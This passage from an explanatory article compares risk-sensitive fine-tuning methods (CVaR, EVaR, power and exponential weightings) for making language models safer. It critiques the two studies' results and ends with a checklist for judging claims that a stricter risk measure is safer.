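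The power and exponential weights rise gradually towards the worst replies. Chittepu and colleagues write that their models consistently produce more safe replies than the baselines, but the versions with equal weights or VaR don't. The version with equal weights is a useful control because it combines the new training method with the old measure. It did about as well as Safe RLHF, so the gain from 92 or 93 percent to 97 probably comes from the emphasis on the tail. On HarmBench, the CVaR version's lead is within the variation between training runs, while the power version's lead is clearer.

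As the two-plan example predicts, the CVaR version had a lower harm score than Safe RLHF over the worst 10 percent of replies but a higher average harm score. An owner who cares about the average would therefore prefer Safe RLHF, although the CVaR version gave more safe replies. The CVaR version was also less helpful, since the helpfulness model rated its replies below Safe RLHF's more often than above them. The power and exponential versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. Training with the new method took two graphics processors instead of four, because it doesn't need one of the networks that Safe RLHF trains.

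Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, ask a different question: can one model work at several levels of caution? They train a language model that takes α as an input, so a user can change it without retraining. The method maximises the CVaR of a reward, with no separate constraint. They compare it with models trained at a single α, and score all of them on the worst 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of replies. Because the level used in training and the level used in scoring vary separately, the results show what a model gives up by training for the wrong one. For a very small model with 70 million parameters, the single-level results included these scores, where higher is better:

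| Trained at α | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive reviews, worst 20% | Positive reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On harmlessness, training for the worst tenth of replies (α = 0.1) gave the best score on the worst 20 percent without lowering the score on the worst 80 percent. On completing film reviews in a positive tone, the model trained at α = 0.1 did better on its worst replies but worse overall, although the spread between training runs was about 0.25, larger than most of the gaps between models. The adjustable model came close to the single-level models. On the worst 20 percent for harmlessness, it scored 8.54, against 8.58 for a model trained at that level. None of the models was trained on the expected reward, so the closest baseline is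 the model trained at α = 0.9.

These numbers need an explanation before anyone relies on them. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, forty times as many as the small model. For harmlessness, every score of the untrained, prompted and single-level models is exactly 0.05 higher than the small model's corresponding score. For the film reviews, every score differs by 0.01. For an eight-billion-parameter model from a different family, the harmlessness scores differ from the small model's by 0.11 to 0.13. Separate training runs on different models shouldn't produce constant differences like these.

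The two language-model studies also compute CVaR differently. Chittepu and colleagues pool the replies to all prompts and average the worst of them. Liu and colleagues average the worst replies to each prompt separately, then average the results over prompts. Suppose a model's replies to 1 percent of prompts always have harm 10 and its other replies have harm 0. At α = 0.1 the pooled CVaR is 1 and the average of the separate CVaRs is 0.1. If the same number of harmful replies were spread evenly over all prompts, both would be 1. The separate version therefore makes a model that always fails on a few prompts look ten times as safe as one that occasionally fails on any prompt, which is a problem if someone might search for those few prompts.

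### A checklist for claims that a stricter measure is safer

1. **Is the cost the same?** Every plan should be scored on the same quantity, pooled in the same way, and with every measure that the comparison mentions. An EVaR for one plan beside an expectation for another says nothing about which is safer.

2. **Is the level the same, and would changing it do as well?** Ask for the older measure at a smaller α or with a tighter limit. If CVaR at 0.2 matches EVaR at 0.7, as it did for the rover, the choice of measure can rest on other grounds, such as which limit people find easier to discuss.

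3. **Do the plans come from the same class, with the same solver or training method?** A policy that the solver finds exactly has an advantage over one that it finds approximately, and a learner with six networks may beat one with two under any measure. The best control changes only the measure and keeps everything else.

4. **Are there enough runs, and of the right kind?** Telling a failure rate of 13 percent from one of 7 percent takes about 390 runs of each policy for an 80 percent chance of success. More runs on the same map or with the same trained network don't help if the result depends on the map or the training run.

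5. **How bad were the failures?** A count of failures can't tell plan A from a plan that fails equally often at a tenth of the cost. Ask for the largest cost and the average over the worst few percent of runs, as well as the failure rate.

6. **What did the safer plan give up?** Look for travel time, return or helpfulness on the same runs. If the older measure with a tighter limit gives up less for the same tail cost, the stricter measure wasn't needed.
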